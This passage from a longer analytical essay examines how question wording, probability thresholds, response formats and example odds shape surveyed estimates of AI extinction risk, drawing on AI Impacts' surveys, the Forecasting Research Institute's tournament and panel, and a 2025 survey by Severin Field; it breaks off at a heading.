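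Measured changes over time also depend on the threshold. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the share who thought such an outcome at least as likely as not rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Agreement with a statement that set the threshold at one half would therefore have tripled. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so a survey with a 10% threshold would have found concern declining.

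The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be sampling error. It may still reflect little change in opinion, because AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two surveys, and the mean answer to a separate question about extinction barely moved (15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023).

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so readers can try other thresholds. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a report by Tom Adamczewski that comes with open-source code for doing so.

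### What "median 5%" means

A median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome means that the middle respondent gave that outcome a 5% chance, so at least half of the respondents gave it 5% or more. People can misread this probability as a share of researchers, and AI Impacts warned in its 2023 post that the median does not mean that about 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

Misreading the 5% figure as a share of researchers is an easy mistake to miss because the actual share is not far off. In 2022, 9% of respondents expected an extremely bad outcome, in the sense of giving it at least even odds. But "5% of researchers" suggests that the other 95% see little to worry about, when nearly half of the 2022 respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. Reading everyone who declines an agree/disagree item as dismissing the risk leads to the same wrong conclusion.

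Most headlines about the 2023 survey avoided that mistake. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes them as variations on researchers thinking there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. This is closer, but it suggests that the field agreed on a figure. On the broadest of the extinction questions, the median was 5%, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since answers can't be below 0%, the most worried quarter of respondents must have answered about 19% or more.

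"Wipe out" is also stronger than the survey's wording. The five-outcome question mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the FAQ, Grace calls this a weakness of the survey. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability.

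### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked directly for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Grace and colleagues report the following answers.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
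| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The version with a time limit got a lower mean than the version without one, as it should. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The result for the loss-of-control version is harder to explain. If humanity dies out because people can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused it. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for instance if a government deliberately used an engineered virus that AI had helped design. The probability for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general, yet the mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher.

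No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. But the groups were random and large, so their averages should follow the same rule. The standard error of the first mean is 23/√1,321, or 0.63 points, and that of the second is 26/√661, or 1.01 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore 1.19 points. The 3.2-point gap is about 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. In 2022 the loss-of-control version also had the higher average, 20.5% against 15.7%, though the groups were much smaller.

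The most obvious explanation is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People often find a specific story more probable than a general claim that includes it, because the detail helps them imagine how it could happen. The wording "human inability to control" AI gives respondents a cause, which they have to come up with themselves when asked about "future AI advances". Another explanation is that some people misread the question. They may have assumed that humans will be unable to control AI and estimated how likely this was to end in extinction. Their higher answers would then be coherent, but they would answer a different question from the one intended.

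The choice between these versions could change the main result of an agree/disagree survey. If researchers agreed whenever they put the risk at 10% or more, most would agree with a statement about loss of control, but only a minority would agree with one about AI advances in general.

The mismatch between the extinction questions and the five-outcome question is larger. On average, respondents gave a 9% probability to an extremely bad outcome on the assumption that HLMI will exist, but 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment from AI without that assumption. For a respondent who holds both average views and is 90% sure that HLMI will exist, the worlds with HLMI contribute 90% × 9%, or 8.1 points, to the 16.2% total. The other 8.1 points must come from the 10% of worlds without HLMI, so she would have to believe that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in 81% of them. Someone could believe this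 if they expected AI to do so before HLMI is developed, but surely few people do.

Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which would account for part of the gap. The response format probably matters too. Respondents can answer a single question with 50% without thinking about what else might happen, but when they divide 100% among five outcomes, they have to leave room for the other four, two of which are good.

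Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. All four medians in 2023 were 5% or 10%, so the choice of question doesn't change whether the typical researcher appears to see more than a negligible risk. The means and the shares of respondents above a threshold are less stable, and agree/disagree surveys report shares of this kind.

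### Two effects on predicted dates

The largest framing effects in these surveys concern dates. AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents when HLMI would be feasible. It asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two milestones are nearly the same, since a machine that can do every task in a surgeon's job can presumably do the job. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

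The 69-year gap is similar to one in the 2016 survey, where the two questions produced answers of 45 years and 122 years, as Grace and colleagues reported.

Small differences in wording might explain some of the gap between the HLMI and full-automation estimates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the full-automation question, respondents estimated dates for four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may have pushed their estimates later. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only whether automation was feasible. The team does not know which explanation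 is right.

The second effect comes from asking about the same event, HLMI, in two ways. The survey asked half of the respondents for the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled forecast would describe the same probability curve either way. But the 50% point came after 17 years among respondents who gave years and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities. AI Impacts doesn't know which method is more accurate, so it combines them with equal weight.

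Counting from 2023, the two groups' forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI being feasible in 2040 and 2057. If a survey asked whether HLMI will probably be feasible by 2050, a respondent whose forecast matched the first group's would agree, and one whose forecast matched the second group's would disagree. Yet the groups differed only in whether AI Impacts gave them years and asked for probabilities, or gave them probabilities and asked for years.

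This is a problem for the threshold model as well as for forecasting. In the model, a respondent compares her threshold with a credence she already has. If many researchers work out their credence while reading the question, and the wording affects the result, a numerical answer is also partly a product of the survey. It still leaves one fewer source of doubt than an "agree", because nobody has to guess the respondent's threshold.

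### The objection that the questions presuppose the risk

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

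Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She has since added in the FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The FAQ also reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, which would be surprising if the later questions had put many of them off.

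Dietterich is right that the assumption that HLMI will exist affects how to read the five-outcome results. If a respondent thinks HLMI has a 40% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly if it does, she gives that outcome only a 2% chance overall. Journalists who report the 5% without the "if" more than double her estimate. But the three extinction questions don't make this assumption and their averages were higher, so the assumption can't explain the substantial probabilities.

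His broader point is that asking about extinction at all makes it seem like a real possibility. This is harder to test because every version of the question mentions extinction, so there is no comparison group. Respondents could still answer zero.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This is a reasonable complaint, because one respondent may have had a rogue AI in mind and another a war, which makes the answers hard to interpret. But specifying a mechanism wouldn't necessarily have made respondents more sceptical. Of the three versions of the question, the one about loss of control comes closest to naming a mechanism, and respondents gave it the highest probability.

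The five-outcome question was the only one in AI Impacts' 2023 survey that respondents could not skip. In the NLP survey, a researcher who thought a statement was meaningless could tick "question is ill-posed". In the AI Impacts survey, the same researcher had to enter percentages or abandon the survey. The published distribution therefore includes people who would have chosen an opt-out answer if offered one, and nobody can identify them. Respondents could skip the extinction questions, and few did, but leaving a box empty is a less inviting way to object than ticking an answer written for the purpose.

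AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little", for people who had come across the topic in conversation a few times. Respondents who chose either one gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to argue that an influx of worried researchers did not create the 5% figure, and it is a good reply to that suspicion.

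But it also means that much of the support for the 5% figure comes from people who had barely considered the subject. Some of them probably had no view at all, in Friedman's sense, until they took the survey.

Grace argues in the FAQ that respondents who write 5% are unlikely to mean something far smaller, such as one in a million. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if many people believed the chance was high and others believed it was tiny, but few believed anything in between. This is a good argument against the idea that many respondents really hold one-in-a-million beliefs, though in at least one experiment the general public's estimates fell enormously after people saw example odds of rare events.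 The argument does less to rule out respondents who write 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows" and would have been equally happy with 2% or 10%.

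## How examples and scales change numerical estimates

A respondent who writes 5% might have written a very different number if the survey had asked for it in another form. In an extreme case, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of college graduates twice, in different forms, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2% the first time and one in 30 million the second.

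### The same people, two answers

The graduates were a comparison group for the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The institute recruited 912 of them through Prolific, a website for study participants. They came mostly from the UK and the US, according to a summary Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues reported both groups' answers in 2023.

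In the first survey, the graduates answered in percentages. In the follow-up, they first saw ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
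|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a one-in-30-million chance means about 270. Suppose every graduate would agree that AI might wipe out humanity if they put the chance at 1% or more, and would otherwise decline to agree. At least half would then agree based on their first answers, but at least half would decline based on their second.

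The institute changed the examples and the response format at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A split-ballot experiment could separate their effects by showing some people the examples as percentages and asking others to answer as "1 in X" without examples of rare events.

Some evidence suggests that the examples affect people's estimates. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger described a further test in which the institute removed the lowest odds from the list, and several people chose whatever was now the lowest. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were just trying to say that, an answer of "one in 30 million" is closer to a verbal answer than to a probability.

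The median for extinction by AI was a similar share of the median for extinction from any cause in both surveys, at 40% in the first and 50% in the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how large any of the dangers are.

### Why small probabilities are hard to give as percentages

Percentages also bias answers, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2% as the graduates' real opinion and the one in 30 million as a distortion. Suppose someone thinks extinction by AI is about as likely as being killed by lightning. As a percentage, that is 0.0003%. If she prefers whole numbers, she can write 0%, which means it can't happen, or 1%, about 3,000 times what she believes. Many people will pick the 1% because they don't want to call extinction impossible. When the answer is given as odds, such as one in 30 million,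 she can express a small probability just by typing a few more zeros.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which advises people who present numbers to the public, suggests that frequencies such as "1 in 1,000" may work better than percentages for chances below 1%. It also reports that people generally find a risk smaller when they read it as "5%" than when they read it as "1 in 20". That finding is about reading numbers, but it may well apply to choosing them too. A respondent who wants a number that feels tiny might stop at 1% on a percentage scale, but go lower than "1 in 100" on a frequency scale because it still sounds alarming.

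Karger thinks people often can't tell 2% from one in 300,000 because everyday life gives them no practice with such numbers. Examples can help. In the interview, he asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the odds for lightning, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to his answer of around one in 50,000. But people know something about how the dangers of bees and lightning compare, while there is no record of past AI extinctions to use in a similar comparison.

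Karger also recalled an interview with Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. If asked whether AI poses a serious risk of extinction, she might well have said no. A number is more informative than a yes-or-no answer only if the respondent has something like a number in mind. If Khan meant the 15% literally, a "no" would have hidden a high credence, but if she meant "not much", it would have recorded her view better than the number did.

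### When "50%" means "no idea"

When people fill in a probability, they tend to answer 50% more often than nearby values. In work published in 1999, the decision researchers Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many of these people use "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech for having no idea. Respondents gave such answers less often when they marked a visible scale instead of filling in a blank.

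These answers matter a great deal for surveys about unlikely events, because they are so far above what most other people write. Suppose that one respondent in ten answered the broadest of AI Impacts' 2023 extinction questions with 50% and meant "no idea". These people alone would contribute five percentage points to the mean. Without them:

- the mean would fall from 16.2% to (16.2% − 5%) / 0.9, or about 12.4%
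- the share giving at least 10% would fall from 47% to about 41%
- the median would probably stay at 5%, since it would be the answer that used to be at the 45th percentile, and answers bunch at round numbers.

The one-in-ten figure is invented. Someone could use AI Impacts' data to count the answers of 50%, but not to separate the respondents who had no idea from those who thought extinction was as likely as not.

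The response format can also affect how people answer when they have no idea. If they have to divide 100% among five outcomes, they might give each 20%. One respondent in ten doing this would add two points to the mean for the worst outcome, rather than the five points added by one in ten answering 50%. That difference could account for about three of the seven points by which AI Impacts' mean for extinction or disempowerment exceeded its mean for an extremely bad outcome.

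Some surveys explain the probability scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely". This should discourage some people from answering 50% when they mean "I don't know". But the instructions only explain 0%, 50%, 100% and the two ranges in between, so 40% and one in a million fall under the same description. They would do little to help a respondent express a very small chance.

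### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The graduates answered a survey, while the 169 people in the tournament spent four months on their forecasts. About half were specialists in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, and the rest were superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. They first made forecasts in private, then argued about them online in teams, with prizes for the most useful explanations.

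The table gives the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Karger's interview. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. In the AI rows, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
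| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The graduates' 2% for extinction by AI lies between the two groups' figures in the bottom row. It does little to confirm those figures, because the graduates' estimate fell by a factor of 600,000 when the institute asked again. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters.

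The 0.38% shows that practised forecasters will give answers below 1% on a percentage scale. A few answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 31 such answers across four of the tournament's extinction questions, 25 of them from superforecasters. Zeros made up between 3% and 6% of the answers to each question.

The experts' median probability of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger was reluctant to read much into these declines. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, and the remaining experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

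Checking who was right about short-term questions hasn't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether anything justifies the specific estimates that people cite in policy debates. Even if that criticism is right, the estimates could still be good evidence of what the forecasters believe, which is all a survey of opinion needs.

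### Sceptics over a thousand years

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. By Karger's account, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

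The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Their estimates of risk were also much closer when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, for a set of bad outcomes that includes extinction.

The sceptics' estimate rises from 0.1% by 2100 to 30% over 1,000 years. However, the 1,000-year question also covered milder outcomes, such as AI causing the human population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. The increase therefore reflects both a longer period and a broader definition, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

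If the danger stayed constant, a longer period alone would not produce such a jump. The study took place in 2023, 77 years before 2100, and a steady risk of 0.1% per 77 years adds up to about 1.3% over 1,000 years. The sceptics must expect the danger to grow after 2100, or think the milder outcomes much more likely than extinction, or both. For the concerned group, a steady risk of 25% per 77 years would come to about 98% over 1,000 years, so their 40% implies that they expect most of the danger this century.

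Karger concluded that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about when it becomes dangerous. If that's right, a sceptic in this study would reject a statement about catastrophe "this century", like the one in the NLP survey, but might well accept it without the date. It would be wrong to count her among the people who think AI is safe. There is still reason for caution about the 30%, because few people can have a considered view of the next thousand years, and people without one might write a middling number.

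Most AI researchers probably don't share the sceptics' view that the danger is more than a century away. When AI Impacts added "within the next 100 years" to its question about extinction or disempowerment, the estimates barely fell. They should have fallen more if many of the researchers expected the danger to arrive later than that.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few months. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how unsure each expert was and how much the experts disagreed. Individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. Responses to an agree/disagree question can't separate the two, because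 a 60/40 split could come from people who are all unsure or from two groups that are both certain.

The panel's latest risk estimates date from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe, now defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

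| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so it would be wrong to report that "experts put the risk at 10%". An expert who gave the two figures for 2100, and assigned a 25% chance to the rapid scenario and 75% to the slow one, would have an overall estimate of 4%. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, but they were different people answering different questions, so the lower figure isn't evidence that worry has declined.

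The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Depending on the number of deaths a survey specifies, the same panel could therefore largely reject the statement that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and largely accept the statement that AI will probably cause a disaster. Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts here, although in 2022 they gave much lower estimates than experts for the worst outcomes.

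### Does quantitative training protect AI researchers?

AI Impacts' surveys asked for percentages and showed no examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that an effect like the one on the college graduates "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, but suggest that researchers' expertise and quantitative training could reduce it.

Experts' estimates may depend less on how a question is asked than other people's do. In an online experiment, Burdea found that people with more education and better numeracy tended to report better probabilities, whichever method she used to elicit them. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally under its announcement of the tournament report, argued that the format probably affected the experts there less because most of them already had views. That argument is weaker for AI Impacts' respondents, since many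 of them had barely thought about the subject.

Some of the evidence against taking numerical estimates at face value comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the first survey by Grace and colleagues, the answers to every prediction question depended on whether the question supplied years and asked for probabilities, or supplied probabilities and asked for years. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents (7%) gave probabilities that fell as time went on, although an event cannot be less likely to have happened within 20 years than within 10. These respondents belong to a highly numerate group, and their error has nothing to do with AI.

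A 1948 experiment suggests that training doesn't stop people from misjudging small probabilities. The psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had people bid for chances to win a prize. The bids overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, and professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology, who understood probability well, showed the same pattern as students. Bidding for a prize isn't the same as estimating a risk, though.

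Grace and colleagues also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and infer that seeing more examples would not make respondents give radically lower ones. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI will think about it more, and because thinking about AI risk is not the same as comparing it with other risks, such as lightning.

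Even a much weaker effect would matter. The graduates' median for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or nearly six powers of ten. The table shows how AI Impacts' median of 5% would change if researchers' answers moved by only a fraction of those powers of ten.

| Size of the effect compared with the graduates | What 5% would become |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.3% |
| One third | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700 |
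| One half | 0.006%, or about 1 in 15,000 |

At one tenth, the median researcher would still see a risk of extinction or disempowerment that few people would call negligible, though many would call it negligible at one half.

The tournament gives some reason to expect an effect towards the smaller end. The superforecasters had months to think and were comfortable with decimals, yet they ended at 0.38%, more than 100,000 times the graduates' second answer of one in 30 million. Even the sceptics in the later study, whom the institute had chosen for their doubts, were at 0.1%, or 30,000 times that answer. If careful thought led people to such a low estimate, both groups should have come much closer to it. But they gave their estimates without the institute's list of rare events.

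## The 2025 Field survey and the claim that risks are overstated

Agree/disagree items are more informative when the same people rate several related statements. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, and two of the results seem to contradict each other. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The second result makes it hard to read the 43% as the share of experts who dismiss the danger.

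### How Field ran the survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten answered. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. The fellowship supported the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. He probably collected the answers in 2024, since one of the texts he gave respondents came out in June of that year.

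Two thirds of the respondents who stated their occupation were academics. Judging by the decimals in the published averages, Field's comparison of professional groups covers 55 academics, 14 people in industry and only 7 safety researchers.

Field based the statements on 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the experts' objections to AI safety concerns, then reworded the nine most common. Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), read a short text, and rated them all again. The percentages here come from the first round.

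Unlike the NLP survey, this one had a neutral midpoint, so the 57% who did not agree that risks are overstated include people who were neutral. Field doesn't report how many chose the midpoint. His mean of 3.13 and standard deviation of 1.19 are consistent with about 9% to 38% choosing it, which would mean that about 19% to 48% disagreed.

### At least a fifth agreed with both

Only 23% declined to endorse the statement that researchers should be concerned. Even if every one of them called the risks overstated, they would make up just 23 of the 43 percentage points. Provided that the same people rated both statements, the share who agreed with both is therefore at least

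43% + 77% − 100% = 20%.

At least 20% of respondents agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned, which is nearly half of everyone who called the risks overstated. The true overlap is probably larger, because it would be 20% only if every respondent agreed with at least one of the two statements. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 33%. People who think the risks are overstated are presumably less likely than others to want researchers to be concerned, so a figure between 20% and 33% seems a reasonable guess.

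Only 17% agreed with a third statement, that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". Therefore, at least 26% of the sample called the risks overstated without agreeing with it. This group makes up at least 60% of those who chose "overstated".

### Overstated compared with what?

A respondent judges whether a risk is overstated by comparing her own credence with the level of risk she thinks other people claim. She can agree that it is overstated because her credence is low or because she thinks the claims are very high. To judge whether researchers should be concerned, she instead weighs her credence by how bad the outcome would be, regardless of what others claim.

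A researcher might give a 3% chance to an AI disaster that kills a billion people. She has mostly heard about the subject from people who put the chance at 30%, so she thinks they overstate it tenfold. But a 3% chance of a billion deaths is 30 million expected deaths, and she would like her colleagues to take that seriously, so she agrees with both statements.

The table adds three other people, on the assumption that each agrees with "overstated" when others claim a higher risk than that person believes, and wants researchers to be concerned when their own credence is 1% or more.

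| Own credence | What they think others claim | Risks are overstated | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | Agree | Agree |
| 3% | 1% | Disagree | Agree |
| 30% | 99% | Agree | Agree |
| 0.01% | 5% | Agree | Disagree |

The people who agree that the risks are overstated have credences ranging from 0.01% to 30%, and the one who disagrees has a credence of 3%. The third row could occur in practice, since the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has publicly put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. In the threshold model, a respondent's threshold for a word like "plausible" doesn't depend on what her colleagues say. But her answer to "overstated" can change because she has read a more alarming article, even if her credence stays the same.

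Some forecasters think AI risks are overstated but are still concerned about them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics' final median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned group. Yet one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. These sceptics would probably agree that the other side overstates the danger, but they would object to being listed as unconcerned.

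Respondents may also have compared different kinds of risk. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person answered that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another mentioned slow structural harms, such as autonomous weapons leading to more military confrontation. Either respondent could consider talk of rogue AI overstated and still expect severe harm from AI.

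Such a question is easier to interpret when it names the comparison. In the poll behind *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* (2026), Gallup asked Americans whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming and, separately, how much they worry about it. In March 2026, 32% said the news exaggerates it, and 35% worried only a little or not at all. These could be largely the same people, so on such a partisan topic, "exaggerated" may well be a decent proxy for "not worried". But answers to the first question also depend on what people think of the news. The share who consider the coverage correct has fallen from 34% in 1997 to 21%, and Gallup suggests that declining trust in the media may be part of the reason.

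Field also found that 42% agreed that AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". This is harder to reconcile with the 77%, because by the same arithmetic at least 19% of the sample agreed with this statement and also wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Some may also tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, in which case that tendency could explain part of the overlap on "overstated" too.

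### Differences between groups and the two clusters

The table gives average ratings for six of the nine statements, with 3 as the neutral midpoint.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Researchers should be concerned about them | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
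| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, even compared with the safety researchers. One of these two groups had 14 people and the other had 7, so the difference between them on safety work could easily be due to chance.

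Someone who treats "overstated" and "should be concerned" as opposites will give ratings that add up to 6, such as 5 and 1, or 4 and 2. The safety researchers' averages add up to 6.3, the academics' to 7.2 and industry's to 7.3. Safety researchers thus came closest to treating the statements as opposites, while the other groups were more willing to agree with both. A safety researcher who hears a colleague call the risks overstated might infer more hostility than the colleague intends.

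Field groups the answers into two world views. In the first, AI is a "controllable tool". People who agreed that the risks are overstated also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off. In the second, AI is an "uncontrollable agent". People who agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge also tended to agree that researchers should be concerned.

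These are clusters of beliefs rather than people. At least a fifth of the sample agreed with both "overstated", a central statement in the tool cluster, and "should be concerned", a central statement in the agent cluster. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The professional groups barely differed on the self-preservation statement, which is central to the agent view.

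At least one later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), treats the clusters as camps. It describes Field's experts as polarised between a tool camp with a low p(doom) and an agent camp with a high one. The term is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Field reports no question about probability, despite the title of his own paper. The later paper infers the low and high probabilities from experts' agreement with statements, and this gives no clear answer for those who endorsed both "overstated" and "should be concerned".

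### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew four AI safety terms. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, and 33% for "the AI alignment problem". The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure includes only people who knew it at least fairly well. About another 16% knew a little about it.

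About half of the sample (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about the term, so at least 14% accepted something like the idea without knowing its name.

Respondents who knew the terms were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the link was weak. For instrumental convergence, the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of the roughly 26 people who knew the term at least fairly well agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

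Some of that difference comes from the safety researchers. They averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, about 4 of the other 19 (21%) agreed. That would shrink the gap with the less familiar group from 26 percentage points to 20, which is near the limit of what chance could produce in groups this small.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, many respondents who don't know the literature have no settled view, and when they answer that risks are overstated, they are giving a first reaction to the statement. The causation could also run the other way, since people who think a risk is small have little reason to read about it. For example, an engineer who decided years ago that AGI was a fantasy would not know what scalable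 oversight means, but would still have a definite opinion about the risks.

The two explanations predict different things. People without a settled view should choose the midpoint more often and change their answers more easily after reading an argument. Field could check the first prediction with his data, but he doesn't report midpoint answers by familiarity. His reading experiment is relevant to the second prediction.

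### What the reading experiment could show

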